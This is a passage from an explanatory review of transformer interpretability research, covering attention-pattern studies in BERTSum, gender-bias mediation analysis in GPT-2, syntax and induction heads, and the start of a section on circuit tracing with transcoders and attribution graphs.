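The matching-token score counts only words that occur at least twice, so it uses the four cells where "dogs" meets "dogs". These add up to 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.6, and dividing by four tokens gives 0.4. The previous-token score uses the weights from "like" to the first "dogs", from "other" to "like", and from the last "dogs" to "other". These add up to 0.6, and dividing by four gives 0.15. A head that spread its weights evenly would score 0.25 for matching tokens and 0.19 for previous tokens, so this head puts more weight than that on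 matching tokens and slightly less on previous ones.

In this example, the highest possible score for matching tokens is 0.5, because "like" and "other" occur only once and cannot contribute. A head can therefore follow the pattern strictly and still score low on a text with few repeated words. The condition also counts a token as matching itself, so a head in which every token put all its weight on itself would score the full 0.5 without connecting the two occurrences of "dogs", the kind of link the researchers had seen with "victim".

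Li and colleagues keep a pattern if at least one head is clearly more relevant to it than the others. In the first version of the study, they suggested using a t-test, at a significance level of 0.01, to check whether a head's relevance is above the average for all heads. Almost any pattern would pass, because some head is always above the average and, with 13,368 validation articles, even a tiny excess would be statistically significant. The later version uses a three-sigma rule, which requires a head's relevance to be at least three standard deviations above the mean. This is stricter but still lenient for 144 heads. If the scores followed a bell curve, a given head would pass by chance about once in 740 cases, but at least one of the 144 would pass about 18% of the time.

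The three-sigma rule can also reject a pattern for being too common. Suppose some of the 144 heads follow a pattern equally strongly and the rest don't follow it at all. With 14 such heads, each lies just over three standard deviations above the mean. Adding a fifteenth raises the mean and standard deviation enough that none of them passes. This is a realistic concern because the same-sentence pattern was widespread in the middle and upper layers.

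A weak filter is a limited problem in this study, however, because the researchers went on to build the patterns into new models. A pattern that had passed the filter by chance would be unlikely to improve a model forced to follow it.

### Fixing and masking attention

Researchers can force a head to follow a pattern in two ways, fixing and masking. Fixing replaces the head's attention weights with set values. For the previous-token pattern, each token puts a weight of 1 on the token before it and 0 on everything else, whatever the text. Masking keeps the head's own scores but rules out some pairs of tokens, as a decoder rules out later tokens.

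With the matching-token mask, the first "dogs" in the example can attend only to itself and the last "dogs", so its weights of 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.25 and 0.75. The words "like" and "other" occur only once, so the mask does not change their weights.

Li and colleagues fixed the two adjacent-token patterns and masked the other two. For their main test, they trained a small transformer from scratch, with six layers of eight heads. In every layer, they assigned one head to each of the four patterns: matching-token, same-sentence, previous-token and next-token. They left the other four heads unconstrained.

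They also tried the patterns on BERTSum itself. They added four new heads to each of its 12 layers through a small side module called a projected attention layer, because overwriting existing heads would have meant a long search for the right ones and a risk of overfitting. The module shrinks each hidden state to 256 numbers, runs its own attention step, expands the result to the original size and adds it to the layer's output. For comparison, they trained BERTSum with the same module but no patterns, so that both models had the same number of parameters.

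The summarisation datasets were CNN/DM (news articles with highlights written by journalists) and NYT-50 (articles from the *New York Times*). WikiSection contains about 19,500 Wikipedia articles on cities, with section headings that show where the topic changes. F1 combines the share of predicted topic boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries that the model finds.

| Model | Dataset | Measure | Without patterns | With patterns |
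|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | CNN/DM | ROUGE-1 | 40.50 | 41.42 |
| Small transformer | NYT-50 | ROUGE-1 | 45.86 | 47.11 |
| Small transformer | WikiSection | F1 | 0.671 | 0.727 |
| BERTSum with added heads | CNN/DM | ROUGE-1 | 42.34 | 42.58 |
| BERTSum with added heads | NYT-50 | ROUGE-1 | 48.56 | 48.74 |

Without patterns, the small transformer was 1.83 points behind the original BERTSum on CNN/DM, and adding the patterns closed half of that gap. The patterns also helped on NYT-50, although the researchers had found them in a model trained on CNN/DM, so they are not specific to one newspaper's style or set of articles.

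The first version of the study also compared the small model with TinyBERT and DistilBERT, two compact models trained to imitate BERT. With 12 heads per layer and BERT's word vectors, the model with patterns scored 41.49 on CNN/DM, compared with 41.43 for TinyBERT and 40.36 for DistilBERT. On NYT-50 it scored 47.02, behind TinyBERT's 47.76. It is impressive that a model using a few rules from a short visual search matched TinyBERT on even one dataset, because TinyBERT is trained on BERT's hidden states and predictions as well as its attention weights.

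In BERTSum the gains were much smaller. On CNN/DM, adding the module without patterns raised the score by only 0.01 points, so nearly all of the improvement came from the patterns. On NYT-50, the module alone added 0.19 points and the patterns added another 0.18.

Li and colleagues also found that the importance scores of the added heads were about a hundred times as high with the patterns as without them. Without the patterns, BERTSum evidently made little use of these heads.

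Li and colleagues also tested topic segmentation on Wiki-727K, a collection of 727,000 Wikipedia articles. In one setting, adding the patterns lowered F1 from 0.511 to 0.473, although the researchers write that the patterns brought gains throughout. The drop is two-thirds the size of the gain on WikiSection, and a developer would want to know the cause before using the method on a large dataset.

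### Which pattern helps

Li and colleagues trained the small transformer with every combination of patterns. On CNN/DM, they scored summaries produced in two ways. In the plain version, the model selects the highest-scoring sentences. With trigram blocking, it also skips any sentence that shares three consecutive words with one already selected, to prevent repetition. The table shows the change from the model without patterns.

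| Patterns | CNN/DM, ROUGE-1 | CNN/DM with trigram blocking, ROUGE-1 | WikiSection, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching token | +0.03 | +0.67 | +0.051 |
| Same sentence or context | +0.05 | +0.20 | 0.000 |
| Adjacent tokens | −0.16 | −0.13 | −0.002 |
| Matching and same sentence | +0.84 | +0.84 | +0.047 |
| Matching and adjacent | +0.07 | +0.46 | +0.050 |
| Same sentence and adjacent | −0.01 | +0.27 | −0.004 |
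| All | +0.92 | +0.86 | +0.056 |

In the plain version, single patterns add almost nothing, and the matching-token and same-sentence patterns help only when used together. Li and colleagues suggest the pair lets the model favour sentences that contain the article's most frequent words, much as older summarisers did by counting words.

On CNN/DM with trigram blocking, the matching-token pattern alone provides more than three-quarters of the full gain, and on WikiSection about nine-tenths. The two CNN/DM columns may differ because sentences full of an article's most common words tend to repeat one another. A model that favours such sentences would pick several versions of the same statement unless blocking removed the duplicates.

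Matching tokens also make sense as an important signal for topic segmentation, because passages on the same subject tend to share words. A head that links repeated words across a possible boundary therefore provides direct evidence about whether the topic has changed.

The summarisation gain might come from the markers at the start of the sentences rather than from repeated words like "victim". The markers are all the same token, so under the matching-token rule as Li and colleagues write it, each marker can draw only on the markers, including itself. Since the classifier scores each sentence from its marker, the rule lets the model compare sentences directly, which would help it select the most representative ones. Retraining the model with the markers exempt from the rule would show which explanation is right.

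The adjacent-token patterns contributed least. On their own they made the summaries slightly worse, and adding them to the other two patterns raised the score by only 0.08 points in the plain version and 0.02 with trigram blocking. Heads with these patterns are easy to recognise on a display and were important in BERTSum, but a small model apparently gains little from having them built in, perhaps because it learns them easily by itself.

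Trigram blocking also changes the results for BERTSum, shrinking the gain from the patterns from 0.24 to 0.11 points on CNN/DM but increasing it from 0.18 to 0.47 on NYT-50. Li and colleagues describe these changes the wrong way round in the appendix to the later version. The benefit for an already well-trained model seems to depend on the method used to select sentences.

### Would any restriction have helped?

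The comparison with an empty module rules out the extra parameters as the cause of BERTSum's improvement, but it does not show that the choice of patterns mattered. Restricting some heads might help in itself, for example by making the heads differ from one another, in which case an arbitrary restriction would work as well as one found by eye. The natural control would be a mask that allows each token as many connections as the matching-token mask does, but to randomly chosen tokens. Neither the paper nor its appendices include this control.

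Attention weights that ignore the text can work surprisingly well. *Synthesizer* (2020) describes transformers that use a single matrix of attention scores for every input. The matrix starts out random and is adjusted during training. In English-to-German translation, a model with this kind of attention scored 27.27 BLEU, compared with 27.67 for an ordinary transformer. When the matrix was left at its random starting values, the score fell to 23.89.

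The summarisation result is more relevant here. On CNN/DM, a model that combined the trained matrix with ordinary attention scored 35.95 on ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words shared with the reference summary, while the ordinary transformer scored 35.77. This 0.18 gain is not far from BERTSum's gain of 0.24 on the same measure, though nobody inspected any heads to design the matrix. The comparison is loose, since that model wrote its own sentences and the combined version had more parameters. Still, it means that BERTSum's improvement is too small to be good evidence for these particular patterns.

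The evidence from the small transformer is better. It gained 0.98 points on ROUGE-L, about five times the gain from the trained matrix. The ablation is also a partial control. Forcing two heads per layer to follow adjacent tokens is a severe restriction, and it lowered the scores, when it should have raised them if any restriction helped. The matching-token pattern therefore probably contributes something specific, and testing a random mask would be a fairly easy way to settle the question.

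Li and colleagues also claim that the models with patterns are "arguably" more interpretable. This is true in a narrow sense, because a developer knows in advance where four heads in each layer can attend. The other four heads are unconstrained, and the developer still doesn't know what information the values carry or what the feed-forward networks do with it.

### Earlier sightings of the same patterns

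None of the three patterns was new. In *Deconstructing BERT*, Vig (2019) used an early version of his own tool to examine BERT's attention on a pair of short sentences about buying strawberries. He described six patterns, including attention to the next word, to the previous word, and to identical or related words. In one head, most of the attention from "store" went to itself and to the other "store". He compared visualisations to Rorschach tests, in which people see what they expect to see, and called his interpretations preliminary.

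Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) reached a similar list by inspecting attention maps in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, which refers to Vig's post. The categories included diagonal maps, where tokens attend to their neighbours, and block maps, where tokens attend to their own sentence. They sorted about 400 maps by hand and trained an image classifier on them to estimate how common each category was across several tasks. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, in *What Does BERT Look at?*, also found heads that attend to a fixed position relative to each token.

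The builders' own group had also seen the matching-token pattern before. *Visual Analysis of Abstractive Document Summarization*, a student project by Ding and Li, one of them the first author of the T3-Vis paper, describes a simpler tool for a summariser that writes its own sentences. They noticed that one or two heads in the summariser's lower decoder layers linked a word in the summary only to the identical word in the article. Whoever examined BERTSum may well have known to look for this pattern.

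This history strengthens the case for visual inspection in general but weakens the case for T3-Vis. People discovered the patterns by looking at attention maps, in Vig's case with an interactive tool, but by the time T3-Vis appeared, anyone could have taken them from the literature. T3-Vis users added the observation that matching-token heads were among the most important in a summariser. This was useful because the matching-token pattern accounted for most of the improvement in the later experiments.

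Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) had already built attention patterns into models in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, taking the patterns from published analyses of translation models. They fixed seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer and left the eighth learnable. The fixed heads attended to the current token, the previous token, the next token, the text further to the left, the text further to the right, the start of the sentence and the end of the sentence.

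Fixed heads helped most when training data was scarce. With 133,000 sentence pairs for Vietnamese to English, BLEU rose from 26.15 to 29.16. With 159,000 pairs for German to English, it rose from 30.86 to 32.95. With 2.9 million pairs, the full-size models did about equally well with fixed and learned heads, and in a setting with still more data, fixed heads lowered the German-to-English score from 34.10 to 33.50 or less. Raganato and colleagues had expected this because a model trained on little data has difficulty learning simple patterns, such as attending to the previous word, and fixed heads build those patterns in.

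The summarisation results fit the same explanation. The small transformer, which had no pretraining, gained 0.92 points on CNN/DM, while BERTSum, which was pretrained on a large amount of text, gained 0.24. The only reported drop was on Wiki-727K, the largest of the datasets. These are only a few comparisons, and the models also differ in other ways. But if the explanation is right, building in simple patterns would do little for today's large language models, which are pretrained on far more data than BERT was.

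Different patterns mattered in the two lines of work. When Raganato and colleagues switched off the previous-token head in their trained full-size models, BLEU fell by about three points in all four directions they tested. Switching off the learned head in the German–English models lowered BLEU by less than one point. In the summariser, adjacent-token patterns were close to useless. The tasks may explain this difference, since translating a phrase depends on neighbouring words, while choosing the main sentences of an article depends on the whole text. A developer therefore can't assume that a pattern from one task will work in another without testing it, and looking at the important heads for the new task is a sensible place to start.

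Researchers can also encourage a pattern without enforcing it. *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers* (2020) describes an extra training loss term that steers attention heads towards simple patterns already seen in trained models, such as attention to the tokens that separate sentences. Models trained this way converged faster and did better on downstream tasks. The patterns again came from earlier analyses, which suggests that published descriptions of attention maps had become a shared source of ideas by 2020.

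Li and colleagues argue that a human is needed because a program cannot automatically search an infinite space of possible patterns. This is correct under their broad definition, which includes conditions such as "both tokens are names", "the two words have opposite meanings" and "one token is the subject of the other". Nobody could list every such condition, but a person looking at an attention head can come up with one that no one had thought to include.

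Although the space of possible patterns is infinite, a program could have checked the patterns already published by 2021. Computing the global relevance of ten or twenty of them for all 144 heads takes a single pass through the validation set, and comparing the results with the importance scores would very probably have identified the matching-token heads in BERTSum. The infinite search space would be a stronger argument for finding patterns by eye if the researchers had found one that was not already published.

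## Looking first and measuring afterwards: gender bias, grammar and repeated text

Many researchers use a visualisation to form a hypothesis and then test it by counting or by changing the model. Jesse Vig, who built BertViz, illustrated the tool with several patterns he had not measured. Within about a year, he had co-written two studies that measured some of them.

### What Vig saw in GPT-2

Vig gave the small version of GPT-2 the prompt "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed once by "She" and once by "He". After "She", the model wrote a reply to the question, which suggests that the nurse is speaking. After "He", it wrote "asked her if she ever had a heart attack", so the man is the doctor. Vig then found an attention head that seemed to link pronouns to the people they refer to, a task known as coreference resolution. In this head, the attention weight from "She" to "nurse"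 was large, while more of the weight from "He" went to "doctor".

He concluded that the model may encode gender bias and that the tool could help people control it. An earlier paper, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019), went further, suggesting that the model was "heavily influenced" by the gender it associates with words and that developers might find and alter the neurons (single components of a vector) that encode gender in this head.

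This is a lot to conclude from one pair of sentences. The doctor asks the question in both, so the roles in the conversation could explain part of what the model wrote. An obvious check would have been to swap the professions and see whether "She" still attended to "nurse".

Vig's other examples were also untested suggestions. In an overview of all of BERT's heads, those that link words across two sentences have a recognisable cross-hatched shape, which could help researchers study how a model detects paraphrases. Many heads in GPT-2 put nearly all their attention on the first token of the input. Vig thought they did this when their usual pattern did not occur in the text, and he proposed giving the model a special empty token to attend to instead. In another GPT-2 head, attention decreased with distance, and a few components of the query and key vectors seemed to cause this. He suggested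 that changing them could give the model a longer context for scientific texts and a shorter one for children's stories.

### Which heads carry gender bias

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, tested the gender example with a statistical method that separates a cause's direct and indirect effects. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. In a language model, changing a word in the prompt corresponds to giving the drug, and an attention head corresponds to the aspirin. Researchers can run the same case under every condition, which a doctor can't do with a patient.

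One of their prompts is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the reading in which "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits the reading in which she is the farmer. They measure bias in a prompt $u$ by the ratio

$$y(u)=\frac{p(\text{was screaming}\mid u)}{p(\text{was caring}\mid u)}$$

They then replace "she" with "he". If the model associates nurses with women, it should link "he" to the farmer, and the ratio should rise. To measure how much of the rise passes through one attention head, they also run the model with the pronoun from one prompt and that head's attention weights from the other. The ratios below are made up.

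| Pronoun in the prompt | Head's weights come from the prompt with | Ratio | Change from the first row | Name of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | she | 0.50 | | |
| he | he | 0.80 | +0.60 | Total |
| she | he | 0.60 | +0.20 | Indirect |
| he | she | 0.70 | +0.40 | Direct |

The effects are proportional changes, so the total effect is 0.80 / 0.50 − 1 = 0.60. The indirect effect is the one that matters for Vig's example because it measures whether changing where the pronoun attends also changes what the model predicts, which the display could not show. In this table the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. They don't have to in a non-linear model, but they approximately did for the heads in GPT-2.

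Vig and Gehrmann's team ran the test on each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, using sentences from Winobias, a dataset designed to expose gender bias in coreference. A few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. Intervening on 10 heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144. The first six heads the selection procedure picked were all in layers 4 and 5. Many other heads reduced the effect.

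One of the three heads with the largest effects was the one Vig had picked out by eye. It attended directly to the person who fits the stereotype. Another attended to the words just after that person, and the third to the person who does not fit the stereotype. Vig had therefore found a head that affects the model's predictions, but he had seen only part of the mechanism. Some of the effect also did not pass through attention at all. For example, the word "he" may make "was caring" less likely whatever the professions are.

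The averages depend on a filter. Vig and colleagues removed the sentences with a negative total effect, then the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. This left 87 of the 160 sentences for GPT-2 Small, which implies that about 44 had no positive effect to begin with. In most of those 44, swapping the pronoun presumably pushed the model against the stereotype. The average total effect was 0.249 with the filter and 0.115 across all 160 sentences. Someone who tried a single sentence in BertViz could easily have picked one where the model didn't show the expected bias.

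For individual neurons, the team used simpler prompts made from 17 templates and 169 professions. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. About 4% of the neurons were enough to reproduce the full effect, and more than half of these were in the first hidden layer or the word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Part of this result follows from the method, because replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" amounts to changing the word. Still, a display of attention weights leaves out an important source of the bias, which is already in the representation of "nurse" before any attention head moves information.

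Larger versions of GPT-2 generally showed larger effects on Winobias, from 0.12 for the smallest to 1.05 for the largest. The concentration in a few heads also appeared in two other models that generate text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet. The results for BERT and similar models were mixed. In BERT-Large, the effect looked concentrated under one method of scoring the continuations but not another, so the finding for these models may depend on the scoring method.

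The display was probably not necessary for the discovery. The text that GPT-2 wrote was enough to raise the suspicion of bias, and earlier researchers had reported gender bias in coreference systems. A scan of all 144 heads would have found the important ones without anyone looking at them first. Visualisation was more useful after the scan, when the researchers plotted the attention of the top three heads to find out what each one did. They suggested that such results could guide attempts to remove bias from a model, but they did not try this.

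### Grammar in BERT

Vig also reported heads that seemed to follow grammar, such as some that linked subjects to verbs. Clark and colleagues noted that he had not done a quantitative analysis, and they did one for the 144 heads of BERT. They first measured simple attention patterns on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five put more than half on the next one, which confirmed patterns that Vig and others had seen by eye.

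For grammar, they used *Wall Street Journal* articles annotated with dependency relations, the grammatical links between pairs of words such as a verb and its object. They treated each head as a classifier whose prediction for a given word is the other word that receives the most attention. They used the best fixed-position rule as a baseline, much as Voita and colleagues did.

| Relation | Best head, % correct | Best fixed-position rule, % correct |
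|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("the cat") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Verb and object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The best results are impressive because nobody trained BERT to label grammar, but they are not typical. Of the nine common relations that Clark and colleagues list, three had a head that beat the rule by more than 40 points. The margin was 13 points or less for the other six, including the subject–verb link that Vig had mentioned. The head for nouns that modify other nouns was no better than a rule that always picks the next word.

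Looking at individual heads was still useful when scoring them. In phrases such as "the company's profits", one head linked the possessive to the *'s*, whereas the annotators linked it to "company". Clark and colleagues counted the head's choice as correct, which gave it a score of 80.5%. This seems reasonable, but it shows that a measured result can depend on what someone noticed while reading examples.

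They also found a coreference head in BERT. Given a phrase that refers to someone or something already mentioned, the head attended most to a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Picking the nearest mention was right 27% of the time, picking the nearest mention with the same main word 52%, and a simple four-rule system 69%. The head did well on ordinary nouns, apparently because it could match synonyms as well as identical words.

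No single head captured grammar as a whole. To measure how much grammatical information the heads held together, Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier that combined the attention weights of all 144 heads with standard word vectors. It identified the correct grammatical parent for 77% of words. A classifier that used the word vectors and the distances between words reached 58%, and one that used attention from a BERT with mostly random weights reached 30%. A tool that shows one head at a time cannot display this combined information, because the classifier weights the heads differently for each pair of words.

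All of this evidence comes from counting rather than from intervening on the model. Clark and colleagues wanted to know what BERT had learned, and they accepted that a head might follow a grammatical relation without affecting the model's predictions. Voita and colleagues' pruning experiments on translation models are better evidence that such heads matter, because syntactic roles survived after most of the other heads were pruned.

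### Grammar in GPT-2

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, made similar measurements on GPT-2 Small with 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. For each head, they calculated the share of attention between words that have a dependency relation. This is nearly the same calculation as the global relevance that Li and colleagues later used for summarisation. Here, the pattern is a grammatical relation between the two words.

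The highest-scoring head in GPT-2 had 42% of its attention on grammatically related words. It almost always attended to the previous token, and adjacent tokens in these sentences have a 42% chance of being grammatically related. Vig and Belinkov discovered this with another measure, which records how much a head's weights at each position vary from sentence to sentence. This head scored 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it was responding to position rather than grammar. A researcher who saw only the 42% score, or a few well-chosen pictures, might conclude that it was GPT-2's best grammar head.

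The same problem may affect their main finding, that attention follows grammar most closely in the middle layers. They compared each layer's grammatical score with the share of all token pairs that are grammatically related. This baseline ignores distance, although the chance of a relation falls from 42% for adjacent tokens to 7% at a distance of five and 2% at ten. Layers 2 to 4 had the highest scores and the shortest average attention distance, so their scores could come partly from attending to nearby words. The fixed-position rule of Clark and colleagues is a fairer baseline.

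Vig and Belinkov also used a program to search 100,000 sentences for those in which an attention head put the most weight on a single token, then read the top results. One head linked a partly written acronym to the words it stands for, apparently to the word that would supply the next letter. Another linked a comma to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia", which could help the model predict the state or country that follows.

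The acronym head supports Li and colleagues' argument that people are needed to think of new patterns. Linguists had already defined direct objects, and annotators had marked them in thousands of sentences, but no dataset suggested looking for a head that handles acronyms. Vig and Belinkov did not count how often this head behaves as it does in the examples, and they say most heads captured several types of pattern.

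### Heads at rest

Inspection also led to a hypothesis about the large weights that many heads put on uninformative tokens. BERT adds a separator token at the end of each piece of text. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to these separators, although an average token in these passages would receive less than a hundredth.

One explanation was that separators collect information about the whole passage for other heads to use. Separators would then attend widely to the passage, but Clark and colleagues found that they put more than 90% of their attention on themselves and each other. The researchers had also noticed that in a head linking objects to verbs, most words other than nouns attended to the separator. They suggested that attention to the separator means "do nothing", much as Vig had suggested for the first token in GPT-2.

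To test this, they calculated how steeply BERT's loss changes with each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, the slopes for attention to separators were very small, which supports the idea. Slopes can miss the effects of larger changes, so removing attention to separators would have been a stronger test.

Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of GPT-2's attention went to the first token on average, and over 97% in some heads. Vig was therefore right that the pattern is common, and BERT's attention to separators makes his explanation of the first token as a resting position more plausible. The most striking line or darkest cell on a display is therefore often a sign that the head is doing very little.

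### Repeated text and induction heads

The most influential head of this kind continues repeated text. Vig and Belinkov came across a possible example in GPT-2 in 2019. It concentrated its attention on individual words in repeated phrases and had the longest average attention distance of any head, 14.2 tokens in sentences that averaged about 28. They presented it as an exception, since long-distance heads tend to spread their attention widely, but did not investigate its function.

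*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explained how such a head can work, using small models with two layers of attention and no feed-forward networks. Suppose the text so far is the random tokens K Q M T K. A head in the first layer copies information about each token's predecessor into that token's vector, so the vector for Q also records that K came before it. At the final K, a head in the second layer, which the paper calls an induction head, attends to the token whose predecessor was K. That token is Q, and the head makes Q more likely as the next token.

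On an attention grid, an induction head produces a line parallel to the diagonal wherever text repeats. If a block of 50 tokens occurs twice in a row, token 60 is a copy of token 10, and the head attends from token 60 to token 11. The matching-token heads that Li and colleagues saw in BERTSum would attend to token 10 instead. The two lines are only one cell apart, so they are easy to confuse, even though only the induction head can help the model predict the next token.

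Elhage and colleagues found these heads by calculation rather than by browsing. They used the model's parameters to work out how strongly each second-layer head reads what each first-layer head writes, and a few heads stood out. They then displayed the attention of these heads on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. The heads often attended to an earlier occurrence of the token that came next, for example in "Dursley". The display multiplied each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector so that attention to a resting token did not dominate it.

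Elhage and colleagues warned that one well-known paragraph is weak evidence of how a head behaves in general. They then tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Random text has no grammar or familiar phrases, so a head that still finds the right token must be using the repetition. The heads did find the right tokens. The researchers also checked the relevant parameter matrices, which had the mathematical properties that matching and copying require.

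Here the calculation showed where to look, and the display helped people recognise what the heads were doing. This is the group's best evidence that displays are useful, because no existing dataset labelled this behaviour. The picture had been available since 2019, but explaining the behaviour also required a theory of how two heads combine and a test on random text.

### From a picture to a score

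Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned the pattern into a definition. An induction head must do two things on repeated random tokens:

- It attends to tokens that came after earlier occurrences of the current token (*prefix matching*).
- Its output raises the model's score for the token it attends to (*copying*).

The simplest prefix-matching score is an average attention weight. If a head puts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its weight on the correct tokens at three positions, the score is 0.8. A program can use a score like this to check every head in a model at every stage of training.

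Olsson's team asked whether induction heads explain in-context learning, which they defined more broadly than the question-answering study of MetaICL did. They measured how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, whether or not the text contained worked examples of a task. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. At a difference of 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same short period.

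The change even made some predictions worse. In the Harry Potter passage, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter". After the induction heads formed, the model was better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter", as one would expect from a mechanism that repeats earlier text.

Two things that develop together may have a common cause, so the researchers also changed the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

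$$k_j^{\text{new}}=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns the number $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ turns it into a share between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer can form an induction head, because each key can already contain information about the previous token. One-layer models, which had shown little in-context learning, now acquired it, and models with more layers acquired it earlier.

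### What happens without induction heads

The most direct evidence comes from removing heads from trained models. Olsson and colleagues found that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads in small models without feed-forward networks. Removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with feed-forward networks, but they rated the evidence that these heads provide most of it as only "medium". A head's importance is harder to judge in these models because attention and feed-forward layers interact, in addition to the usual problem of redundant heads.

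The researchers had no removal tests for their largest models, so they relied on the timing of the change, the similarity to small models, and some striking examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that met the definition of an induction head on random tokens also attended to the matching words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another helped classify lines such as "June grape" and "blue pear" by finding earlier lines of the same type, with about 65% of its attention on correct positions. These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than copy, but the researchers picked them out of a very large number of heads and call this part of their evidence anecdotal.

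*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a removal test on models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which are larger than the small models in Olsson's study. The task was to predict artificial token sequences whose structure the models could learn only from the context. When the researchers set the output of all induction heads to zero, the two smaller models did no better than chance. The largest became much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little or no difference, so the damage did not come simply from removing that many heads.

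Other work has explained how induction heads arise. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed the training of a simplified two-layer transformer on a minimal task. They found that only three directions in the model's parameter space accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The training time needed for the head to appear grew with the square of the input length.

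Induction heads are therefore well established as a mechanism for continuing patterns in a text. It is less clear how much they help a large model learn a task from a few worked examples in ordinary language. Continuing artificial sequences requires what induction heads do, but other heads may matter more for tasks in ordinary language. Researchers could test this by removing induction heads and, for comparison, the same number of other heads while a model answers questions like those in CommonsenseQA, with and without worked examples.

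## Inspecting learned features and computation graphs in larger models

The case studies so far examined parts that a transformer has by design, such as attention heads and hidden states. In larger models, many researchers first break the activations down into smaller units called features, then trace how these lead to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of this method developed at Anthropic.

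### From neurons to features

A feed-forward network consists of neurons, units that each compute one number. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The model can tell the concepts apart as long as they rarely occur together, but the first neuron's activation changes for all three.

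Attention heads have a similar problem. A head can perform unrelated functions on different texts, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that several heads may share one function. Chuang and colleagues' hallucination detector relied on many heads, which is consistent with this.

To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network that describes the activations with a few features chosen from a very large set. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to imitate the model's feed-forward networks:

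$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\big)\qquad\quad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ contains the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ approximates the feed-forward output. JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. Because of the sum, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of all later ones.

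Training minimises the squared difference between the imitation and the real output, plus a penalty for active features. The penalty for each feature levels off as its activation grows, so it mainly limits how many features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token.

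Features are learned without labels, so researchers name each one by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it promotes. If the texts are all about Texas, they call it a "Texas" feature.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features lead from a prompt to one output token. The researchers build one by first replacing the model's feed-forward networks with the transcoder. The replacement version of an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original half the time on prompts where the original was right but not very confident.

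The replacement model is too inaccurate for studying a particular answer, so they correct it separately for each prompt. They add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the real output, and they copy the attention weights from the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute that output through different steps.

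The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely output tokens and the corrections, which the researchers call error nodes. An edge from a feature $s$ to a feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the first feature and $w_{s\to t}$ measures how strongly the second responds to it. All the edges into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold. In this made-up example, the target is a "Texas" feature:

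| Source | Activation | Strength of connection | Edge weight | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| "state" feature | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Error node | | | 0.4 | 0.13 |

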